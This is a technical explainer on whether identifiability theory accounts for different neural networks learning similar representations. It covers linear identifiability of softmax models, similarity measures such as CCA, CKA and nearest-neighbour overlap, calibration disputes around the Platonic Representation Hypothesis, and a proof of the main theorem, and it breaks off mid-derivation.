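# Does identifiability theory explain why different neural networks learn similar representations?

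## What do identifiability and universality mean, and how could one explain the other?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. A layer of 1,000 units, or neurons, produces 1,000 numbers, so each input becomes a point in a 1,000-dimensional space and a dataset becomes a cloud of points.

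Training starts from random weights, which an optimisation algorithm changes step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data. The random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seeds finish with different weights. Their representations still tend to be alike. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of similar representations in networks with different seeds, widths, architectures, training data and objectives. *Universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn similar representations, features or circuits.

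Identifiability theory, which comes from statistics, suggests a reason why different networks learn similar representations. If only one way of representing the data is compatible with the best possible predictions, then every network that predicts well enough must end up near it. The theorems always leave some freedom in what counts as the same representation, and the amount of freedom determines what they can explain.

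### Embeddings, unembeddings and the softmax

Much of the theory concerns networks with a particular last step. The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for the input, the *embedding*, and holds a vector $g(y)$ for every possible label, the *unembedding*. The inner product of the two is the label's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

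For example, in two dimensions, if $f(x) = (1, 2)$, $g(\text{cat}) = (3, 1)$ and $g(\text{dog}) = (1, 1)$, the logits are 5 and 3, so the network gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token (a word or part of a word), and $g$ is a lookup table with one vector per token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that the same formula covers ordinary image classifiers, the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, and some methods that learn from unlabelled images.

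### Identifiability, and what it leaves open

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, so that unlimited data would determine the setting. Suppose a scale shows the true weight $a$ of a parcel plus a constant error $b$ and random noise. The settings $a = 2, b = 3$ and $a = 4, b = 1$ give the same distribution of readings around 5, so no number of weighings can distinguish them. Unlimited data would determine only the sum $a + b$. All the pairs with the same sum form an *equivalence class*, a set of settings that yield the same distribution.

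The weights of a neural network are never identifiable in the strict sense. In the simplest case, given by Roeder and colleagues, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weights but not the function. The representation at that layer changes only by a *permutation* of its entries. Roeder and colleagues therefore study the functions $f$ and $g$ instead of the weights, and require uniqueness only up to a simple transformation.

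Factor analysis, an older example, explains many observed variables, such as scores on school tests, by a few hidden factors. If the factors are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, their joint distribution is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the factors therefore leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in their review, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Two independent uniform variables, for instance, fill a square, which looks different after most rotations. Independent component analysis relies on this difference. The size of the equivalence class therefore depends on assumptions about the data as well as on the model.

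The softmax predictor's representations can change in even more ways without affecting its predictions. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose we double the first coordinate of $f(x)$ and halve the first coordinate of both unembeddings. The embedding is now $(2, 2)$, the unembeddings are $(1.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and the logits are still 5 and 3. In general, we can replace $f$ by $Af$ and $g$ by $(A^{-1})^\top g$ for any invertible matrix $A$ without changing any prediction. Roeder and colleagues proved that, if the labels are diverse enough, two networks of this form with identical predictions can differ only by such a transformation, a property called *linear identifiability*.

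| Two representations differ by | What they share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| a permutation, perhaps with changes of sign | the values of each single neuron, up to sign | the order and sign of the neurons |
| a rotation or reflection | all distances and angles between inputs | what any single neuron responds to |
| an invertible linear map | the quantities that a linear function can read out | distances, angles and nearest neighbours |

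Each class in the table contains the one above it, so a theorem that identifies representations up to an invertible linear map guarantees less than one that identifies them up to a rotation. Unlike a rotation, an invertible linear map can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. If three inputs are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three moves the second to $(3,0)$, so the third becomes the nearest.

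### Consistent or correct: two kinds of identifiability

Two training runs can learn similar representations even if neither has recovered anything true about the world. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work often conflated agreement between runs with recovery of the truth, and they define each separately.

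*Statistical identifiability* is consistency across retrainings. Take all the parameter settings that minimise a model's expected loss, and choose a group $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed transformations, such as the rotations. The representation is statistically identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for any two minimisers $\theta$ and $\theta'$ some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

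$$\| f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \| \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm here is the largest distance over all inputs, ignoring a set of inputs with probability zero. The match is exact when $\varepsilon = 0$, and Nelson and colleagues use the term *near-identifiability* when $\varepsilon$ is positive.

*Structural identifiability* relates the network to the hidden variables $u$ assumed to have generated each input, such as the position, colour and lighting of an object in a picture. It requires that for every minimiser some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives $\| h \circ f_\theta - u \| \le \varepsilon$. Nelson and colleagues trace this second meaning to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have produced the observed distribution.

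They illustrate the gap with a straight line fitted to curved data. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, least squares on enough data always returns the line $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$. The fit is reproducible, but it doesn't match the curve. The reverse implication does hold in the exact case, since two networks that both match $u$ up to a transformation in $\mathcal{H}$ also match each other up to such a transformation.

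Statistical identifiability is enough to explain why two runs of the same training recipe learn similar representations. It doesn't cover networks with different objectives, because its definition compares minimisers of a single loss within a single parameter space. Structural identifiability could explain why those networks are similar. If a theorem for each objective shows that it recovers the same hidden variables, then the two networks must also resemble each other. This explanation requires assumptions about how the world generates data, and Nelson and colleagues observe that existing results make different assumptions for different models, which is why they call convergence between models "largely unaddressed by existing theory".

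### What "universality" can refer to

Claims of universality differ in what they compare. The weakest concerns the geometry of the last layer, the cloud of embeddings $f(x)$. A second concerns the intermediate layers, whose representations still go through much nonlinear computation before the prediction. Stronger claims concern features or circuits. A *feature*, in the informal usage that Simon and colleagues describe, is an internal variable that a network encodes in its activations, such as whether a text is in French. A *circuit* is the way successive layers transform and combine features. Two networks might have matching features, or even matching single neurons, which some studies have found, according to Simon and colleagues. The claim that they have matching circuits is about how the networks compute, and it would not follow from a match between the results at one layer.

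The claims also differ in how unlike the networks are. They range from the easy case of two seeds of one architecture to agreement across modalities, for example between a model of images and a model of text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture by Huh and colleagues, concerns agreement across modalities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the claim that representations across modalities grow more similar as networks scale, which suggests convergence to a shared statistical model of reality. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes two claims. The first is that two solutions to the *same* task are very highly aligned. The second is that solutions to *different* tasks, built on a common underlying world, have a surprisingly high minimum similarity. Evidence for either claim is easily mistaken for evidence of the other, and an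 explanation of the first need not extend to the second.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the explanation of universality by identifiability runs as follows.

1. The models approach the same optimal predictor.
2. That predictor fixes the representation up to a class of transformations.
3. Near-optimal models are close to that class.
4. The result covers the layers and the models in which researchers observe similarity.
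5. The measures that they use detect this kind of similarity.

The first premise requires the networks to predict the same thing, but they don't have to learn the true probabilities. Nelson and colleagues point out that it is enough for the model family to contain a unique best approximation to those probabilities, which every successful run then reaches. An image classifier and a language model have no predictor in common, so for them the argument has to rely on shared hidden variables instead.

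The theorem of Roeder and colleagues establishes the second premise for the last layer of softmax models. But it assumes exactly equal predictions, which no two real networks have, so the third premise is needed as a separate claim. Suppose one network gives an unlikely token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This difference barely changes the loss, yet the gap between that token's logit and the logit of a likely token is about 7 units wider in the second network. Networks with small differences in prediction might therefore still have large differences in representation.

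If the first three premises hold, a short calculation bounds how far apart two trained networks' representations can be after a linear map aligns them. Let $f^*$ be one representation that yields the optimal predictor, and let the two networks have representations within $\varepsilon$ of $T_1 f^*$ and $T_2 f^*$, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are invertible linear maps. Applying $T_1 T_2^{-1}$ to the second representation brings it within $\varepsilon(1 + s)$ of the first, where $s$ is the largest factor by which $T_1 T_2^{-1}$ stretches any vector. For rotations, $s = 1$ and the bound is $2\varepsilon$. If $s = 100$, the bound is $101\varepsilon$, which may be too loose to guarantee any similarity. The size of the equivalence class therefore affects both what the networks share and how well the guarantee holds when training is imperfect.

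The fourth and fifth premises connect the mathematics to what researchers have measured. The choice of layer can change the finding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity between language models of 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score on which 1 is a perfect match. The choice of measure matters too. A score built on nearest neighbours can be low for two representations that are linearly equivalent, as the three stretched points show. It can also be high when the representations differ in many other ways. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence for Platonic convergence comes from neighbour overlap, a far weaker criterion than the agreement that the hypothesis asserts.

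### Who makes the argument, and with what reservations

The fullest case for it comes from research on self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on labels derived from the data, for instance by recognising that two altered copies come from the same picture. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifiability theory shows how Platonic convergence *can* arise there. Many objectives that look unrelated are versions of one loss, the cross-entropy between the predicted and the actual distribution. Under suitable assumptions, a network that minimises this loss recovers the hidden variables behind the data up to a linear map. Networks with different objectives would then resemble each other because each has found the same variables. This version of the argument therefore takes the structural route.

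Reizinger and colleagues heavily qualify this explanation. The theorems assume infinite data and a network at the global optimum of its loss, and they do not cover initialisation or the course of training. They also assume unrealistic sources of data. One well-known proof, for the image method SimCLR, places the hidden variables evenly on a sphere and assumes that altering a picture shifts them equally in all directions, which does not describe the large crops that make such methods work in practice. Some trained networks lose part of the hidden information entirely, so Reizinger and colleagues infer that the Platonic hypothesis can hold only "for a set of models". They add that different alterations of the training images may lead to different "Platonic ideals", because a variable that the alterations never change is provably recoverable, while others can collapse.

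They also concede that the hypothesis compares two learned representations with each other, whereas most of the theorems compare one learned representation with an assumed truth. Reizinger and colleagues call the first relation *relative* identifiability and the second *absolute* identifiability. Their relative notion is broader than the statistical identifiability of Nelson and colleagues because it allows the two networks to have different architectures and losses.

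Simon and colleagues also briefly state the argument that representations converge at the global optimum of several kinds of objective, given a suitable source of data. They list it alongside other candidate explanations. In some simplified networks with random features, similarity follows from the law of large numbers alone, and in deep linear networks it follows from the training algorithm's bias towards particular solutions. Neither explanation requires the optimal predictor to determine the representation, so similarity between two networks is not by itself evidence that identifiability produced it.

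## How similar are independently trained networks, and can the measures tell?

Any explanation of universality has to fit the amount of similarity researchers find, which depends on how they measure it. For most measures, researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives matrices $X$ and $Y$, one per network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Researchers usually centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.

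### What the measures compare

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds matching directions. It weights the columns of $X$ and the columns of $Y$ so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This correlation is $\rho_1$. CCA then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives $\rho_2$, and so on. A common summary is the mean of all the $\rho_i$. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the $\rho_i$, because the weights can undo it.

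*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), in its usual linear form, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large inner product in the other. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but stretching a single axis does not.

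*Mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN) is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same set in the second, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Only the ranking of distances matters here, so even a nonlinear distortion has no effect if it keeps the distances in the same order.

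An older measure, the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*, rotates one cloud of points as close as possible to the other and adds up the squared distances that remain.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible linear map | Distortion that keeps the order of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| Linear CKA | no effect | can change the score | can change the score |
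| Procrustes | no effect | can change the score | can change the score |
| mKNN | no effect | can change the score | no effect |

If we stretch the horizontal axis by a factor of three, the earlier points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ become $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Between the original and stretched points, CCA is 1, CKA is about 0.75, and mKNN with $k=1$ is two thirds. Linear identifiability guarantees only the CCA score. A low CKA between two networks therefore does not contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, and a high CKA shows more similarity than the theorem implies.

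### Networks that differ in seed, width or training data

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks and tested it on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier. The copies were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one copy should therefore be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and 1.4% for mean CCA, which is worse than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the measures did reasonably well on the same test.

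The test shows that layers at the same depth are more alike than layers at different depths, but not that they are nearly identical. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks agree only along the directions in which their activations vary most. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the two networks shared a subspace of about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

They also found that CKA between networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and that early layers reach this level at smaller widths than later layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Their similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so training must produce most of the resemblance.

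### Vision models and language models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues rests on comparing vision models with language models, which is harder because the two can't take the same input. The researchers gave the vision model a picture and the language model the accompanying text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats their experiment with 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia, 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five. For each of the 204 combinations, it compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keeps the highest score. More capable language models have higher neighbour overlap with the vision models, with a correlation of 0.85 between capability and mKNN ($k=10$).

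The overlap is low, which we could not tell from a correlation of this size. Shi and colleagues measured mKNN for 15 vision–language pairs on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. With 256 images and $k=10$, the median was 0.091, so a picture and its caption shared about one of their ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would score $k/(n-1)$, or 0.039. With 16,384 images the median fell to 0.0085. That is about fourteen times the chance level of 0.0006, but more than 99% of the neighbours still differ.

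Koepke and colleagues found a similar fall in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and concluded that the modalities share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ compares the models at a finer scale as the set grows, because the ten nearest images out of 16,384 are much closer to a given image than the ten nearest out of 256. When $k$ grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly constant, with medians for $k=10$ and $k=100$ within 4% of each other.

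The overlap still falls at different rates for different kinds of model pairs. At the median rates that Shi and colleagues report, doubling the number of images cuts the overlap by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained with different seeds. Copies of one model thus agree on fine detail that a vision model and a language model do not share, so an explanation of the similarity between seeds must account for much more agreement.

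### Which properties vision models share

A single score cannot show what two networks have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, they used the layer before the output to compute the similarity between every pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's similarities with 50 dimensions, giving every photograph a value of zero or more on each dimension. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.

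To find out which dimensions recur, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another, measured how well each pair agreed across the photographs, and corrected for chance. A dimension's *universality* is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model agree at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reach only about 64% of the possible agreement.

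Human raters looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Among the most universal, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together with visual appearance. The dimensions that models share are therefore mostly about what an object is. They don't dominate, however, because removing a universal dimension damaged the approximation of a model's similarities no more, on average, than removing one specific to that model.

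Mahner and colleagues also asked what makes a model's dimensions more universal. Neither its number of parameters nor its accuracy on ImageNet correlated reliably with its average universality. This fits poorly with the idea that vision models converge as they become more capable, although the study measured recurring dimensions and not the overlap of neighbours. Architecture and training set size made no significant difference either. Some of these comparisons were so small that a real effect could easily go undetected. The test of language supervision, for example, included only nine models. The training task did matter among 23 networks with the same architecture and data. Those trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image tasks had the least universal.

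### How unrelated representations can score highly

In the example of the three points, CCA would have been 1 for any second set of points, as long as neither set lay on a line, because a linear map can turn any centred triangle in a plane into any other. Kornblith and colleagues prove the general version. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its representations of those inputs are linearly independent, then every measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score for all such layers. The widest models in the vision–language experiment had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so CCA could not have separated related models from unrelated ones at that width. Testing for linear equivalence requires many more inputs than dimensions, or a map fitted on some inputs and tested on others.

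CKA avoids this complete failure but still rises with width. Two unrelated layers of widths $p$ and $q$ have $p \times q$ pairs of neurons. In a finite sample, each pair has a small correlation by accident, and CKA adds up the squares of all of them. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs of the two models:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}{n-1}$$

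Here $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. A layer whose variance is spread evenly over 100 directions has an effective dimension of 100, so two such layers score about 0.1 by chance on 1,024 inputs. For two independent sets of 1,000 Gaussian noise points in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.5.

The inflation also affects networks that are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for two noisy copies of a shared signal. If half the variance of each copy comes from the signal, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows. Kornblith and colleagues did not correct for this when they found that wider networks are more similar, so part of their trend may be an artefact. The chance level of mKNN, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on the width.

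Depth adds a further bias when researchers report the best match over all layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer network have 768. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing in common.

### Does the convergence survive calibration?

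The remedy in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is to measure what chance alone would produce. The procedure shuffles the texts so that they no longer belong to their pictures, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. It then sets a threshold $\tau$ that at most about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescales the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

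A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. If the reported score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, the same maximum has to be computed for each shuffle. On synthetic noise, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and depth.

After calibration, all 204 vision–language pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. However, the correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, while for mKNN it barely moved, from 0.85 to 0.84. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. The study therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.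 But the correlation for linear CKA is still positive, so calibration weakened that measure's evidence of global convergence without eliminating it.

Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because it depends on the effective dimension. When the procedure calibrates the maximum over pairs of layers, the threshold ends up near the highest chance level of any pair, even if a different pair produced the real maximum.

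Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.40 with a vision model, and the highest chance level over all their layers is 0.10, so its calibrated score is about 0.33. A larger language model has a best score of 0.50, but one of its other layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the highest chance level to 0.30, so its calibrated score is about 0.29. The larger model now looks less similar to the vision model, even though its best-matching layers may have a low chance level. This reversal can't happen with neighbour overlap, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

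Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
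| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level, as the explanation requires. The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed where this level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, at either the middle or the end of the models, the trend kept its sign after calibration in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

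Their evidence also has weaknesses. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. They recorded in advance a prediction that calibration would lower the trend for Pythia by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.04. They also expected the trend for LLaMA-1 to persist when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88.

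The two studies also disagree about a debiased version of CKA whose average chance level is zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calibration lowers its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 in each family. One difference is that the earlier study correlated similarity with capability across all language models together, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within a family.

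Even the surviving trend in neighbour overlap depends on a seemingly minor preprocessing choice. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling every vector to unit length. Shi and colleagues found that the trend for mKNN at the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84 with the clipping and −0.92 without it. The evidence that models and modalities have something in common is thus much stronger than the evidence that they have more in common as models grow.

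### Do the measures track what networks can do?

Calibration corrects similarity scores for chance, but it doesn't show which differences between two representations matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes.

They began with two simple checks on BERT, a 12-layer language model. The first compared copies trained from different random seeds. Changing the seed affected PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, more than a large change in depth did. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network.

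The other check deleted directions from a layer, starting with those of least variance, until the layer differed more from the original than a second seed's layer did. This took 97% of the directions when the difference was measured with CKA, about 85% with Procrustes and about 55% with PWCCA. With 97% deleted, the accuracy of a *probe*, a linear classifier trained on the activations, had fallen from 80% to 63% at telling positive from negative film reviews, where guessing gives 50%.

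Both failures follow from the formulas. CCA gives a direction with tiny variance as much weight as one with large variance, so noise in low-variance directions can dominate the score. CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks, so a few high-variance directions can hide differences in the rest. Two networks can therefore have a CKA close to 1 and still differ in information that a probe could use.

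Ding and colleagues then turned the checks into a benchmark. They collected networks that differ in some respect, such as seed or layer, and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference. For every other network, they recorded how far its accuracy was from the reference's and used the measure to compute how dissimilar the two representations were. A higher rank correlation between these two quantities means the measure tracks accuracy on the task better.

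| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe on a question-and-answer task | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Inference on unusual sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Inference with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
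| Seeds of both training stages | Inference with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Recognising corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

No measure was best in every test, but Procrustes was always close to the best. Later evaluations, including the 2025 benchmark ReSi by Klabunde and colleagues, add evidence that measures with different invariances can support different conclusions.

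The lower half of the table covers inputs unlike the training data, on which networks with different seeds can behave very differently. The measures were computed only on representations of ordinary inputs, but they still detected some of the differences on unusual sentences, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They were almost uninformative on the last three tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on those tasks for any measure to detect the differences, or that the two stages of training produce variation that is hard to separate.

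## What does the theorem prove about two models with identical predictions?

The explanation works only if the optimal predictor determines the representation up to some class of transformations. There is a short and complete proof of this claim for the last layer of softmax models. Roeder and colleagues published a version of the proof in 2020, adapting methods from independent component analysis. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) contains a proof of the claim from weaker assumptions.

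### The statement

Take two models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, with the same labels and the same number of dimensions $d$. Pick any label $y_0$ as a reference and measure every unembedding from it:

$$g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$$

The reference is needed because predictions depend only on differences between unembeddings. Adding one vector $c$ to every unembedding adds the same number, $f(x)^\top c$, to every logit, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

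The *diversity condition* requires the embeddings $f(x)$ to span the $d$-dimensional space, meaning that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of embeddings. The differences $g_0(y)$ must also span the space.

Suppose the two models give every label the same probability for every input, and at least one of them satisfies the diversity condition. The theorem then guarantees a single invertible matrix $A$ such that, for every input $x$ and label $y$,

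$$f(x) = A\,f'(x), \qquad g_0(y) = A^{-\top} g_0'(y),$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$.

The networks that compute $f$ and $f'$ can be highly nonlinear and have different architectures, because the proof uses only their outputs. The proof also makes no assumption about how the world generates the data. The theorem therefore relates the two models to each other but doesn't show that either has recovered the hidden variables behind the data.

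### The proof

The first step is to remove the softmax denominator, which is a complicated function of the input. It cancels when we divide the probability of a label by the probability of the reference label. The logarithm of this ratio is the label's *log-odds*:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = g_0(y)^\top f(x)$$

The two models have equal probabilities, so they also have equal log-odds:

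$$g_0(y)^\top f(x) = g_0'(y)^\top f'(x)$$

This is one equation for each label. By the diversity condition, we can choose $d$ labels whose vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let $G$ be the $d \times d$ matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let $G'$ contain the other model's vectors for the same labels. The $d$ equations then become

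$$G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x).$$

A square matrix with independent columns has an inverse, so we can solve for $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = A\,f'(x), \qquad A = G^{-\top} G'^\top$$

The matrix $A$ contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every input. The two nonlinear functions therefore satisfy the same $d$ linear equations at every input, which makes them linearly related.

To show that $A$ is invertible, we choose $d$ inputs whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent. We make these embeddings the columns of a matrix $F$, and the second model's embeddings of the same inputs the columns of $F'$. Then $F = AF'$, and since $F$ is invertible, so are $A$ and $F'$. The second model's embeddings therefore also span the space, even though we assumed diversity only for the first.

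For the unembeddings, we substitute $f(x) = Af'(x)$ into the equation for the log-odds:

$$f'(x)^\top A^\top g_0(y) = f'(x)^\top g_0'(y)$$

This holds for every input, and the vectors $f'(x)$ span the space, so $A^\top g_0(y)$ must equal $g_0'(y)$. Multiplying by $A^{-\top}$ completes the proof.

Roeder and colleagues state this last part for the unembeddings $g$ themselves. That claim is slightly too strong, because in general no linear map can reproduce the effect of adding the same vector to every unembedding.

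Many output layers also add a constant, or bias, to each label's logit. The same steps then give $f(x) = Af'(x) + c$ for some fixed vector $c$. To show that $A$ is invertible in this case, we also have to measure the embeddings relative to that of a reference input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues define diversity in this stricter way in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025).

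The equation $f(x) = Af'(x)$ follows from the predictions at $x$ alone. If two language models' predictions match on ordinary text but differ on some unusual kind of text, the matrix that relates their embeddings of ordinary text need not relate their embeddings of the unusual text.

### When the diversity condition holds

We need at least $d + 1$ labels to get $d$ independent differences. Language models usually have far more. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-2 easily satisfy the condition.

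Having enough labels doesn't guarantee diversity, since thousands of unembeddings could still lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is not a practical concern because networks start from random weights, and random vectors have zero probability of being exactly dependent. However, the differences between unembeddings can span the space and still be very small in some directions. If the models' predictions are only nearly identical, inverting $G$ then magnifies the small mismatches between them.

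Classifiers often have fewer labels than dimensions. For example, the CIFAR-10 networks of Kornblith and colleagues had ten classes and 64 units in the layer just before the output. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so the predictions can fix at most nine of the 64 dimensions. Two of these networks shared only about ten dimensions in that layer, which fits this limit, although the measurement doesn't show why they shared so few.

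The earlier cat-and-dog example shows what happens in the other dimensions. The unembeddings $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ differ by $(2, 0)$, so the second coordinate of the embedding doesn't affect the prediction. Changing the embedding from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 100)$ raises both logits by 98 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second network could change this coordinate by a different amount for every picture and still make the same predictions. No linear map would then relate the two networks' embeddings.

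Marconato and colleagues give an example with three labels in two dimensions, which is enough labels for diversity. They place the unembeddings at $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Subtracting the first from the other two gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which both lie on the vertical axis. Adding a cosine wave to the horizontal coordinate of the embeddings therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, but it bends the embeddings in a way that no linear map can undo.

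### Models without diversity or with different widths

Marconato and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for any two models with the same labels, whether or not the models satisfy the diversity condition or have the same width. They discard the parts of the vectors that cannot affect a prediction.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the space that the embeddings span and $\mathcal{G}$ the space that the differences $g_0(y)$ span. Projecting $\mathcal{G}$ onto $\mathcal{F}$ gives a subspace $\mathcal{M}$, and projecting $\mathcal{F}$ onto $\mathcal{G}$ gives a subspace $\mathcal{N}$. If $P_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{N}}$ are the projections onto these subspaces, then

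$$f(x)^\top g_0(y) = \big(P_{\mathcal{M}} f(x)\big)^\top P_{\mathcal{N}}\, g_0(y).$$

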